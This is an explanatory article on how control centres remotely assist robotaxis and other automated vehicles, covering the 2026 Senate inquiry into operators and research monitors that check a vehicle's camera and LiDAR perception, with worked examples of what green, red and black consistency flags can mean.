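# Remote supervision of automated vehicles: what control-centre operators need to see of the vehicle's perception

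## What does a control centre for automated vehicles do?

In a control centre for automated vehicles, people monitor, assist or remotely drive vehicles that have no driver on board. Many of these vehicles are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers; others are shuttles and freight trucks. In ordinary traffic, the vehicle's automated driving system (its sensors, computers and software) steers, brakes and accelerates. People in the control centre deal with situations the system cannot resolve alone, such as an unusual road closure. They also do many tasks unrelated to driving, such as answering passengers and arranging tows. "Remote operator" is a general term for the job, though companies use their own titles, such as "remote assistance agent" at Waymo and "tactician" at Zoox.

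Domonoske (2026), in *Are robotaxis finally here?*, counted about a dozen large American cities where robotaxis were everyday technology in August 2026. Alphabet's Waymo leads the industry. Amazon's Zoox had just received approval for commercial service, and Tesla was running pilot services in a couple of cities.

A remote operator has no direct view of the road. Video from the vehicle's cameras, vehicle data and maps reach the control centre over a network, with a short delay. How much the operator can do with this information depends on who is driving at that moment and how the operator learns that something is wrong.

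### Monitoring, assisting, driving

Remote monitoring means watching vehicles and their status without intervening. The driving system drives, and the person does not interact with the vehicle until they notice a problem. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) compiles the tasks of a control centre from 21 publications and divides remote monitoring between two roles. A fleet manager monitors many vehicles, their schedules and their error messages. A remote operator monitors a single vehicle's status, its cabin and the traffic around it.

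In remote assistance, the driving system still drives, but a person answers a question or suggests a path. Usually the vehicle starts the exchange by sending a request. An operator who notices something while monitoring can also start it, though Wolf and colleagues prefer that the request come from the vehicle. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compared the work to that of a dispatcher advising a human truck driver.

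In remote driving, the operator controls steering, braking and acceleration in real time. The operator may start it by overruling the driving system, or the vehicle may request it because its own driving functions have failed. The operator has to watch continuously, and any delay in the video delays their reactions. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance using the definitions in J3016, the standard for the industry's vocabulary. A remote driver performs part or all of the driving task. A remote assistant helps the trip continue while the driving system performs the whole task, so the standard sets no real-time requirement for the assistant.

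Some operator tasks do not fit neatly into these definitions. Wolf and colleagues list a further task, remote intervention, in which the operator orders a stop or releases a stopped vehicle without steering it. Help with perception is also hard to classify. If a vehicle has stopped for an unknown object and the operator tells it that the object is a plastic bag, Wolf and colleagues count this as assistance. But J3016 makes detecting objects part of the driving task, which the driving system must perform itself, and Bogdoll and colleagues conclude that the standard leaves the status of such help unclear.

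### Perception in plain words

Perception is the part of the driving system that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Cameras supply images, LiDAR sends out laser pulses and measures distance from their reflections, and radar does something similar with radio waves. The software uses this data to compute an object list, which gives each detected object's class, size, distance, time of detection and confidence (a score the software assigns to the detection). For example, an entry might describe a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 14 metres ahead, detected 0.2 seconds ago with a confidence of 0.83.

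In a conventional design, the software that plans the vehicle's path uses this list, not the video. A pedestrian missing from the list does not affect the plan, even if an operator can see her clearly on the screen.

Some vehicles run two perception systems, for instance one on camera images and one on LiDAR data, and software can compare their lists of detected objects. The comparison covers only a region of interest around the vehicle, computed from its speed and steering, because a disagreement about a parked car far behind the vehicle hardly matters. Researchers in Clausthal, Germany, call this region the safe zone.

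A minimal risk condition is the stable state, usually a stop, that a vehicle enters when it cannot continue safely. Some risk remains, since a car stopped in a fast lane is still an obstacle. Situation awareness means noticing what is in a scene, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For example, an operator might notice a figure at the kerb, understand that he is a road worker holding back traffic, and expect him to wave the cars on shortly. A driver builds up this awareness over the whole journey, but an operator who answers a request usually has to build it from a screen, starting partway through the scene.

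### One request, from start to finish

Aurora's letter is one of seven that American companies sent to Senator Edward J. Markey of Massachusetts in early 2026, and together they are the fullest public account of how this work is done. Motional's letter describes a request step by step. A robotaxi reaches a pick-up area and detects that its lane is blocked. It classifies the situation as unusual, stops safely and sends the control centre a request, with information on the scene and a proposed plan.

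Motional's operators can see the vehicle's surroundings through its exterior cameras and sensors, but they cannot see the cabin. They may approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another, such as two successive lane changes to get round a blockage. Just before carrying out the suggestion, the driving system checks it against the vehicle's current surroundings. If the system detects an object in the planned path, the vehicle stays where it is. Otherwise it carries out the manoeuvre and drives on. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, the vehicle remains in its minimal risk condition and Motional may send staff to it.

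Waymo's process is much the same. According to the company's letter, software matches each request with an available operator certified for that type of request. On average, the reply arrives within "a matter of seconds", including the time the operator takes to look and respond. The operator then returns to a general pool. The driving system keeps working on the problem in the meantime, and Waymo says it resolves the vast majority of requests before a person answers. In one example from Waymo, the vehicle delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the vehicle backed up to make space, the operator proposed merging again, and the vehicle merged.

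All seven companies rely on this last check, the driving system's ability to reject advice. It guards against stale or careless suggestions, but it appears to be limited by what the same system perceives. This is an inference from the design, not something the companies state. If the system fails to detect a cyclist in a suggested path, it cannot reject the path because of the cyclist, and the operator may be the only one able to notice the danger. The check can also fail when the operator is wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo vehicle had passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from an operator.

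### Staffing and authority

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) opened its inquiry on 3 February 2026 with letters to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that some of the company's operators work abroad. Members of both parties objected. The office of Republican Representative Buddy Carter asked the Secretary of Transportation to investigate, citing road safety and national security.

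On 17 February, Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 operators are on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. About half of its operators work in Arizona and Michigan, and half in two cities in the Philippines. An Event Response Team, which handles collisions and dealings with the police, is based entirely in the United States. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives the same figures but takes them from the company's reply, so it does not independently confirm them.

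These figures work out to roughly 43 vehicles for each operator on duty. The ratio does not measure workload, because Waymo's operators do not each watch a set of vehicles, and it does not show how many vehicles one person could watch. The 70 operators were those on duty at one time in February, and Waymo covers the day with staggered shifts, so it must employ considerably more. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, from September 2026, puts the fleet at over 3,800 vehicles but mistakenly gives 70 as the total number of operators Waymo employs.

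The authority that the companies give their operators varies more than their shared vocabulary suggests. The table draws on the companies' letters and, for several of the delays, on follow-up correspondence that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey summarised in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Each delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way.

| Company | What operators may do | Where they work | One-way delay |
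|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information and advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | Michigan | 100–140 ms; at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Approve plans, suggest paths | Nevada | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, send commands; drive at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not given |
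| Waymo | Give advice, suggest paths | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad (medians) |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest paths | United States | At worst 333 ms |

Tesla differs from the other companies in its use of remote driving, which its letter describes as a last resort for a vehicle in a bad position when every other measure has failed. An operator can take control only when the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less, and the system then limits its speed to 10 mph. Tesla does this to move the vehicle promptly, without waiting for someone to reach it.

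Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that comes close. A specially trained operator in the United States could prompt a stopped vehicle to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get it off a fast road and onto the shoulder. As of February, nobody had used the tool outside training. Waymo also reports that the certification organisation TÜV SÜD audited its programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed an industry guideline. Waymo says the audit examined, among other things, whether the work was remote assistance rather than remote driving.

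Delay was one of the most sharply disputed points. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but concedes that nobody has identified a dangerous limit for remote assistance. The companies reply that the driving system drives the vehicle in any case. This reply is mostly convincing for remote assistance, because the 100-millisecond difference between Waymo's American and foreign centres is small compared with the seconds an operator takes to look and answer. But those seconds also mean that an answer can be out of date however fast the network is. The objection still applies to remote driving, and Tesla, the only company whose operators may drive its robotaxis, gave no figure for delay.

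### What the companies kept back

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its operators step in. Markey had asked for the number of sessions per mile or per trip, and for the share of sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's plan.

The companies gave different reasons for withholding the figures. Waymo called them trade secrets that would show competitors its engineering progress, and withheld its ratio of operators to vehicles for the same reason. It added that a raw count of requests is "not material" to judging the driving system, since so many requests resolve themselves. May Mobility argued that the rates change constantly and that companies do not measure them in a standard way, so comparing them could mislead. Nuro cited security and privacy, and Tesla cited trade secrets. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies. Motional gave no rate, but reported that help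 with unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now. This change in the mix does not show whether operators step in more or less often than before.

Senator Edward J. Markey considers the missing figure the most important one. His office wrote to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, that the refusals raise questions about the vehicles' "true level of autonomy". Amy Witherite, who heads a law firm and may have a commercial interest in the matter, told School Bus Fleet that companies were expanding without telling anyone how often a human has to prevent a disaster. Her wording goes beyond the evidence, since Waymo's requests include checks on whether a cabin is clean, and the company says they are not designed for avoiding collisions.

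Waymo is right that raw counts of requests can mislead, because a cautious system that sends a request whenever its confidence drops slightly would look worse than a reckless one that never sends any. But Markey also asked for the share of sessions in which a person changed the plan, and Waymo withheld that figure too. The objection does not apply to it, because it would leave out requests that resolve themselves.

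Waymo's published numbers give a rough upper limit on operator time per trip. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Spread over 400,000 weekly trips, that is at most about a minute and three quarters per trip, including idle time and work after collisions. Operators therefore are not driving these vehicles remotely for whole journeys. Because each interaction lasts only seconds, the limit is consistent with operators helping rarely or several times on every trip.

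On 31 March 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published its findings, urged the federal regulator to investigate and promised a bill that would cover operators' location, qualifications and delay and set reporting requirements. Local politicians have also taken up the subject. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a November 2026 proposal that would let Washington, DC set ratios of operators to vehicles and limit operators' hours.

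Markey asked fourteen questions in his letter, on subjects from driving licences to encryption, but none about what operators have on their screens or whether anything there indicates how well the vehicle's perception is working. The seven companies volunteered little about either. Zoox said the most, writing that its tool lets operators see what the driving system sees and hears and what it intends to do. None of the companies mentioned a signal that would alert an operator when the vehicle's own description of the road is wrong.

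## How does a vehicle check its own perception?

A moving vehicle has no independent record of the street around it, so its software can only check its list of detected objects by comparing the list, or the sensor data behind it, with something else. That might be the output of another perception system, the data used to train its own system, the list from a moment earlier, a map, or what other vehicles have detected. Any of these comparisons can reveal an error but can also miss one.

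University researchers have built several monitors that make such comparisons. A group at Clausthal University of Technology (TU Clausthal) has developed the Connected Dependability Cage, which pairs monitoring software in the vehicle with a control centre that receives the software's results, along with camera images and LiDAR data.

The group has built two versions of the connected dependability cage. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam et al., 2023) describes one for parcel delivery vans. This version checks whether the LiDAR detects an obstacle in the van's path and whether the camera image is usable, but does little to check whether the LiDAR data is correct. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib et al., 2026) describes a version that monitors perception itself. The software compares the object lists of several AI perception systems,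 and a separate anomaly monitor checks whether the scene resembles the training data.

### Which objects count

The Clausthal software narrows the scene to the region of interest before comparing any objects, partly because distant mismatches hardly matter. Another reason, according to Aslam and colleagues, is that LiDAR usually has a longer range and a wider field of view than a camera, so the LiDAR list often contains objects that the camera could not have captured.

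The calculation uses the vehicle's speed, steering angle, braking distance and dimensions. The region is a rectangle on a straight course and a segment of a circle in a bend. Its inner part, the clear zone, covers the braking path, and the focus zone adds a constant margin around it. The delivery van can drive in fully automated mode only when the focus zone is free of obstacles. If a remote operator switches the van to a slower, limited mode, the software checks a smaller area, so the van can pass through a narrow gap that had made it stop. The 2026 version uses the whole region in every mode to compare perception systems.

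*Detecting What Matters* (2025), which looks for unfamiliar objects in a similar "danger zone", gives a formula simple enough to work through:

depth of the region (m) = 2 × speed (m/s) + minimum safe distance (m)

The software then turns the region by the steering angle. With a minimum distance of 5 metres, chosen here for illustration, the region reaches 15 metres ahead at 18 km/h and 33 metres at 50 km/h. Its length grows linearly with speed, but braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car that starts braking after half a second and slows by 5 metres per second every second needs about 26 metres to stop from 50 km/h, which is well within the region. From 108 km/h it needs 105 metres, but the region reaches only 65. Under these assumptions, the region is shorter than the stopping distance above roughly 64 km/h. The formula therefore suits city streets, but on a motorway an object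 could enter the region too late for the car to stop.

The region also has to stay within the area that the sensor covers. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) starts from the left and right edges of the vehicle's predicted path and drops every point behind the LiDAR. It then adds up the lengths of short path segments until they reach the braking distance, and keeps only the points visible from the sensor. Without the last step, the ground behind a parked van could be mistaken for free space because no laser reflections come back from it.

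### Comparing two object lists

TU Clausthal calls the component that compares the lists the AI Perception Validator. Its inputs are the region of interest and one object list from each perception system. All the positions refer to the centre of the vehicle's rear axle, so 14 metres in one list means the same as 14 metres in the other. The group's 2024 version, for one camera-based and one LiDAR-based system, works like this:

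1. Compute the region of interest from the current speed and steering angle.
2. Discard all objects outside the region from both lists.
3. If both lists are now empty, return "consistent".
4. Otherwise, look for a counterpart to each object in the other list. The class must be the same, and the distance, width and height must agree within set thresholds.
5. If every object has a counterpart, return "consistent". If an object stays unmatched past a timeout, report an inconsistency.

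The following detections are invented. A vehicle drives down a narrow street at 8 m/s (29 km/h), and its region of interest reaches 20 metres ahead. Distances may differ by up to 1.5 metres, widths by up to 0.5 metres and heights by up to 0.3 metres. The timeout is half a second. Each entry gives the class, followed by the distance, width and height in metres.

| Camera list | LiDAR list | Result at this moment |
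|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, 14.6, 0.6, 1.7 | Pedestrian, 14.0, 0.5, 1.7 | Match |
| Car, 18.9, 1.8, 1.5 | Car, 17.1, 1.8, 1.5 | No match: distances differ by 1.8 |
| Van, 20.8, 2.0, 2.4 | Van, 19.6, 2.0, 2.5 | No match: camera entry lies outside the region |
| No entry | Cyclist, 11.2, 0.6, 1.7 | No match: no counterpart |
| Truck, 38.0, 2.5, 3.6 | Truck, 35.5, 2.5, 3.5 | Both entries discarded |

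Three objects are unmatched, but the validator does not report an inconsistency yet. The car and the van are parked. After 0.2 seconds the vehicle is 1.6 metres closer to them, and the camera's estimate of the distance to the car has improved to 16.6 metres. The LiDAR's estimate is 15.5 metres, a difference of 1.1 metres, so the car now matches. Both entries for the van now lie inside the region, 1.2 metres apart, and they match as well. The cyclist is still missing from the camera list after half a second, so the validator reports an inconsistency.

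The timeout prevented two false alarms but delayed a justified one by half a second. The vehicle travelled 4 metres in that time, and would have travelled almost 7 at 50 km/h.

Both systems can locate the same object but assign it different classes. If the camera-based system labels the cyclist a pedestrian, the two entries do not match, although either label should make the vehicle slow down. In the Clausthal design, an inconsistency raises a safety flag and starts recording the sensor data and the conflicting outputs, which engineers can later use for training. In the group's parking-lot test, an inconsistency also triggered an emergency stop.

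### Where the thresholds come from

Two perception systems that are both working correctly will still give slightly different measurements. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that cameras, even in stereo pairs, estimate distance less accurately than LiDAR, and that LiDAR typically scans 10 times per second. At that rate, a vehicle driving at 10 m/s towards a parked car covers a metre between scans, so a camera image and a LiDAR scan taken a tenth of a second apart can disagree by a metre with no error in either. A timeout on new LiDAR data that is shorter than a tenth of a second would often expire before the next scan arrived.

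The Clausthal group's 2024 paper on the validator attributes the thresholds to empirical tests and hazard analysis. In the 2026 version, Aslam and colleagues mention only the hazard analysis and give no numerical values for the thresholds. In a hazard analysis and risk assessment, engineers list what could go wrong, judge how severe and how likely each case is, and derive safety requirements from these judgements.

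Tests show how far apart two lists typically are when both systems are working properly. A threshold below that level would raise constant false alarms. The upper limit comes from hazard analysis, which shows how large an error can get before it becomes dangerous. If ordinary camera error already exceeds that limit, no threshold will work, and the vehicle needs better sensors or a lower speed. If a paper reports only one of the methods, readers cannot tell whether there is any room between the two limits.

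The delivery van is an example of tuning by experiment. Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* that its LiDAR detector counts the laser points inside the region and reports an obstacle once the count exceeds a threshold. This worked on a model car in the laboratory, but the full-size van, PLUTO, had eight LiDAR sensors and drove outdoors, where the data contained far more noise, including "ghost points" that correspond to no real object. The team added a cut-off by height and grouped the remaining points into clusters so that stray points would not stop the van.

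They then drove PLUTO towards a stationary obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h and adjusted the settings until it always stopped at least a metre short. With the noise filter, it also completed several laps without an unnecessary stop. These results are encouraging for one track at low speed, but they do not provide an error rate. The team used the same runs to choose the settings and did not test moving obstacles. They also report that the height cut-off does not always separate the road surface from objects on it.

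### Two systems or three

When two lists differ, the software cannot determine from the lists alone which is right. If only the LiDAR list contains a cyclist, the camera-based system may have missed a real one, or the LiDAR-based system may have reported one that does not exist. Aslam and colleagues compare this to a Byzantine failure, in which a component can fail in any way, including by sending plausible but false data. The vehicle can still respond cautiously, for example by stopping.

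A third perception system makes a majority vote possible. In the 2026 design, a majority of the independent perception systems must confirm each object in the region before the software merges it into the final description of the scene. A component called the voter excludes any system whose output deviates too far, and the vehicle continues with the others.

Voting carries a risk of its own, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each system misses a given pedestrian with a probability *p* of 1%, and the misses are independent. Two systems both miss her with probability *p*², or once in 10,000 encounters. They disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), or about 2% of the time, and a vehicle that stops at every disagreement would stop often. With three systems, the probability that at least two miss her is

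3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 0.0003

or about three times in 10,000. In nearly all of these cases the remaining system has detected her, but a strict majority vote would still remove her from the scene. The third system lets the vehicle drive on through most disagreements. In exchange, the vote loses the pedestrian about three times as often as a pair of systems that stops the vehicle whenever they differ. The software could avoid this by treating any single detection close ahead as real, but false detections would then cause more stops. In practice the misses are not fully independent. Darkness or an unusual posture can be a common-cause error, so the real figures would be worse for both designs.

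The Clausthal group's test car, a Volkswagen ID.3, ran two AI perception systems, both built from open-source software. Two systems cannot produce a majority when they disagree, so the group has not yet tested its voter on majority decisions.

The design also includes a fallback that does not use AI. It groups LiDAR points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, classifying rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians. Engineers can inspect these rules line by line. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* similarly bases its safety monitor on LiDAR alone, partly because the data can be processed without a learned component. The monitor reduces each scan to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to either side. These distances can show that something is in the way, but not what kind of object it is.

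This kind of detector is most useful against missed obstacles. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) focuses on these misses because they recur in the fatal automated-vehicle collisions it surveys. It adds that verifying a neural network is NP-complete even for simple properties, so the effort can quickly become unmanageable as networks grow. A simple LiDAR detector is easier to verify, but it shares its sensor with the LiDAR-based AI system. If the LiDAR is dirty or damaged, both may fail together, and a vote that counts them as independent would be misleading.

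### Is the camera image usable?

A camera check works on the sensor data before any software has identified objects. TU Clausthal's Camera Validator measures the sharpness of each image. A sharp image has abrupt changes in brightness at the edges of objects, and an image taken through a covered lens has few of them. If the sharpness falls below a threshold, the software marks the image invalid and the van stops.

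According to Aniculaesei and colleagues, leaves on the lens and poor light at night can both reduce sharpness below the threshold, so the remote operator has to look at the image to find the cause. Someone at the vehicle has to remove leaves, whereas darkness may mean that the van should not be driving there at all. The group tested the check by holding a cloth in front of the camera, and had to adjust the settings for each camera and for outdoor light.

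Checking the sharpness of a camera's image is cheap and needs no second sensor, but it detects only some camera faults. A frozen image can remain sharp, so the software also needs to check the age of the data. A small patch of dirt may hide a pedestrian while the rest of the image keeps the overall score high. A plain wall close to the lens could also give a working camera a low score.

A check may also cover only some of the vehicle's sensors. *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles used for Last-mile Delivery* (Aslam, Aniculaesei and colleagues, 2023) explains that in the LogiSmile project, which demonstrated the same van in Hamburg in 2022, the "sensor data" status referred only to the front camera. A "valid" result therefore gave no information about the rear camera or the LiDAR.

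### Does the scene resemble the training data?

A sharp image can still show something the perception system was not trained on. An anomaly monitor checks for such images, often with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a small set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. Engineers train the autoencoder only on familiar images, so it should rebuild those well and unfamiliar ones badly. The difference between the original and the copy can then serve as a measure of unfamiliarity.

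A common measure of this reconstruction error is the mean squared difference over all *n* pixels,

*E* = (1/*n*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)²

where *x*ᵢ is the brightness of a pixel in the original and *x̂*ᵢ its brightness in the copy. Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021), in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the errors on the training images. About 1% of the training images themselves therefore lie above it.

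Researchers tested the method on small pictures of handwritten digits. They trained the autoencoder on every digit except 2, 3 and 5, then gave it 100 images each of familiar digits, unfamiliar digits and letters. The ordinary autoencoder could tell letters from digits, but it missed 83% of the unfamiliar digits. The strokes of a 3 resemble those of an 8, so a network trained to redraw an 8 may also redraw a 3 quite well. The same problem can arise on the road, where two street scenes may look nearly identical even though pedestrians are about to step onto the crossing in only one of them.

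Rausch and colleagues narrowed the middle layer of the network, which holds the compressed image, to between log₂ *k* and *k* units for *k* known classes. For seven digits this means three to seven units, and they used seven. They also reshaped the other layers. With both changes, misses fell to 8%, and the method wrongly flagged 8% of the familiar digits.

The next version compared classes instead of pixels. It ran the digit classifier on both the original image and the copy, and flagged the image if the two classes differed. For instance, a 3 might be redrawn so poorly that the classifier labels the copy an 8. This version flagged all the unfamiliar digits and letters, but its false alarms rose to 20%.

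Rausch and colleagues argue that a false alarm is less serious than a miss. That holds for a single decision, though a vehicle that brakes sharply for no reason can cause a collision. At the false-alarm rate in their test, a camera delivering ten images a second would produce about two false alarms every second unless the software combined results over time. The test had no misses among 100 images, but the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. The researchers also say that digits differ from road images and that the results do not generalise.

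The 2026 Clausthal version uses road images from the ID.3's front camera. It draws on autoencoders and on GANomaly, a related method that trains one network against another. It can also flag familiar objects that behave in an unfamiliar way, such as a cyclist riding on one wheel. The design calls for a switch to the non-AI fallback when an anomaly is found, but the tests did not include that switch or measure error rates. Aslam and colleagues tried one scene for each monitor in a parking lot. They described this evaluation as qualitative and plan quantitative tests on public roads. Each monitor reacted as intended, but one scene is too few to estimate how often it would miss a hazard or stop without cause.

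### Comparisons over time, with a map and with others

Some checks need only the object list and its recent history. An object that was 14 metres ahead and appears 30 metres ahead a tenth of a second later would have moved at 160 m/s, so at least one of the entries must be wrong. Aniculaesei and colleagues describe an example in SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system built by Borg and colleagues. A set of rules checks, among other things, whether the perceived situation is consistent with the laws of physics, and an anomaly detector examines the camera images for unfamiliar content. Such rules can catch detections that flicker or jump, but they are of little use against steady errors. A pedestrian who never appears in the list has no earlier position to compare, and a poster mistaken for a parked car stays still, as a real parked car would.

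A map gives the vehicle a reference that does not depend on current sensor data. If the map shows a traffic light 40 metres ahead and the camera-based system finds none in clear weather, either perception is failing or the vehicle is not where its software places it. The check works only for fixed objects, so it cannot reveal that perception has missed a pedestrian. Roadworks can also make the map wrong while perception is right, and vehicles are likely to request help there.

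Other vehicles and roadside sensors can help reveal errors in a vehicle's perception. *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring* (Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining scene descriptions from several connected vehicles and roadside sensors into a collective estimate of what should be there. If a vehicle's own description differs from this estimate, its perception may be degraded. A roadside camera is a useful check because it is unlikely to have a dirty lens or be blinded by the sun at the same time as the vehicle. Vehicles from the same manufacturer provide a less independent check because they may run the same software, with the same gaps in its training.

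This check also has to allow for differences in viewpoint. A camera on a mast may show a child behind a parked van whom no sensor on the vehicle could detect. This difference is not evidence about the quality of the vehicle's perception, but the warning would still be valuable. The clocks and position data of the camera and the vehicle must also match closely, or a moving cyclist will appear in two places.

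Above all, another observer has to be present. Lower Saxony has a test network covering 280 km of motorways and other roads, including 71 masts on the A39 motorway that carry cameras and can exchange data with suitably equipped vehicles. Aniculaesei and colleagues hope to connect a control centre to it. Most roads have nothing comparable, so Aslam and colleagues treat such data as a welcome extra layer of safety that cannot replace on-board checks.

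## What do a green, a red and a missing flag mean?

The Clausthal software compares the camera's object list with the LiDAR's and sends the result to the control centre, where it appears as a coloured flag on the operator's screen. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) defines three colours for this consistency flag. Green means that the two lists are consistent, and red means that they are inconsistent. Black means that the AI Perception Validator, the component that compares the lists, is not receiving data.

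These definitions describe the lists, not the road. The vocabulary of ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics, helps to distinguish the two. As Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, a fault is an abnormal condition, such as a cracked lens, that can make a component fail. An error is a difference between a computed value and the correct one, such as an object list that lacks a cyclist who is on the road. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour, such as braking for cyclists.

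The consistency check compares two computed lists, either of which may be wrong. A red flag is therefore evidence that at least one list contains an error, and a green flag is evidence that neither does. The strength of this evidence depends on how often each system goes wrong and how often they go wrong together.

### What green can mean

The validator returns green when every object in the region of interest has a counterpart in the other list, but also when both lists are empty.

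The table applies these rules to a cyclist in front of the vehicle. The detections are invented. Wherever both lists have an entry, the sizes and distances agree.

| On the road | Camera list | LiDAR list | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist in the region | Cyclist | Cyclist | Green |
| Cyclist in the region | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Green |
| Cyclist in the region | No entry | No entry | Green |
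| Nothing in the region | No entry | No entry | Green |
| Cyclist beyond the region | No entry | Cyclist | Green |
| Cyclist in the region | No entry | Cyclist | Red |
| Nothing in the region | Cyclist | No entry | Red |
| Anything | Not received | Not received | Black |

Agreement between the two systems confirms a correct description only if both list the cyclist as a cyclist. The flag is still green if both mistake him for a pedestrian. If both miss him, the flag is the same colour as on an empty street. An operator can tell these cases apart only by also checking the video and the detected objects.

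Other consistency checks have the same limitation. *Failing to Learn* (2017) describes a monitor that looks for a detector's mistakes by comparing the detector's output over time and between the two images of a stereo camera. If the detector misses an object in every frame and in both images, the monitor cannot find the error, because there are no detections of that object to compare.

The published Clausthal algorithm can also produce a wrong green flag because the lists give an object's distance but not its direction. Suppose one pedestrian stands at the left kerb and another at the right, both 12 metres ahead. The camera-based system detects only the person on the left, and the LiDAR-based system only the person on the right. Class, size and distance agree, so the entries match and the flag is green, although each system has missed someone. The rules also let several objects match the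 same one, so three pedestrians in one list could all match a single pedestrian in the other. The actual program may be stricter, since it needs an object's position to decide whether the object lies in the region.

### What red and black leave open

An operator who sees only a red flag cannot tell which object went unmatched, which list contained it or which attribute differed. The flag may mean that one system missed a pedestrian, or that the two systems measured the width of a parked car slightly differently.

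A flag may also be out of date if the screen keeps the last colour between results. Unless both lists are empty, the published algorithm returns a result only in cycles in which it has removed an outdated object. Aslam and colleagues do not specify what the screen shows in the other cycles.

Black means that the software has not compared anything. A sensor, a perception program or a connection inside the vehicle may have failed, or perception may be working normally, with only the validator's copy of the lists missing. Black is therefore not a milder form of red, and it does not justify carrying on as if the flag were green.

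The definition does not specify whether one missing list is enough to turn the flag black. Suppose the camera list stops arriving while the LiDAR list continues. Following the published steps, the software would remove the old camera entries after the timeout. Any LiDAR object in the region would then have no camera counterpart and would turn the flag red. On an empty street, the same failure would leave two empty lists and a green flag, unless the software separately checks whether messages are still arriving.

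A frozen camera is harder to notice. If it keeps sending its last image with new timestamps while the vehicle is standing still, the parked cars in that image still match the LiDAR list, so the flag stays green until something moves into or out of the region. This can happen when a vehicle has stopped to request help.

The connection to the control centre can also fail, and then the vehicle cannot send any flag, even a black one. The operator's screen must itself detect that no new result has arrived, or it may go on showing the last colour it received.

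### The scenes in the laboratory

Aslam and colleagues first tried the flag in 2024 on a 1:8 scale model car. The track was made of black martial-arts mats with street markings, and a wooden dummy stood in for a pedestrian. The car and everything around it were stationary.

The team placed the dummy where the LiDAR-based system detected it but the camera-based system did not. The flag was green when the dummy was outside the region of interest and red when it was inside. In another scene, both systems detected a traffic light inside the region, and the flag was green.

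All three results matched the team's predictions and show that the program follows its rules. They also show that a green flag can appear even when the camera-based system has missed something. The system missed the dummy in both scenes that included it, and the flag was green in one and red in the other only because the dummy's position relative to the region had changed.

On a moving vehicle, this rule delays the warning. For example, a vehicle is driving at 8 m/s, with a region that reaches 20 metres ahead and a timeout of half a second. A pedestrian stands 40 metres away, and only the LiDAR-based system detects her. The flag stays green for two and a half seconds, until she is inside the region, and for another half second until the timeout expires. By then she is 16 metres away, which is enough distance to stop from this speed. But an operator who glanced at the flag two seconds earlier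 would have seen green, even though the camera-based system was already missing her.

The laboratory test cannot show how often the flag is right. The team arranged each outcome by choosing where to put the objects, and three scenes are far too few to estimate an error rate. No scene included an object that both systems missed, and none tested the black flag.

### The scenes in the car park

In the 2026 test with the Volkswagen ID.3, Aslam and colleagues put a box with a poster of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera-based system classified the poster as a truck. The LiDAR-based system registered a few points there but did not assign them to any vehicle class. When the box entered the region of interest, the monitor raised its safety flag and the car made an emergency stop.

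The correct description was a box on the road, and neither the LiDAR-based nor the camera-based system gave it. An operator who trusted the LiDAR list and told the car to continue could have sent it into the box, so stopping was sensible. If the same poster had hung on a fence at the edge of the region, the same disagreement between the systems could have caused a needless stop.

The poster produced a red flag because the two systems reacted differently to it. A car-sized box might have made the LiDAR-based system report a vehicle too. If the classes and measurements had matched, the flag would have been green even though both lists were wrong.

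The other scene tested the anomaly monitor, which has its own flag. A person lay in the road, directly in the car's path. The perception system's training data included pedestrians, but none in this posture. The monitor reported an anomaly, the car made an emergency stop, and the software recorded the scene. The team retrained the perception model with this recording and repeated the test. This time the model recognised a pedestrian, the monitor raised no flag, and the car made no emergency stop.

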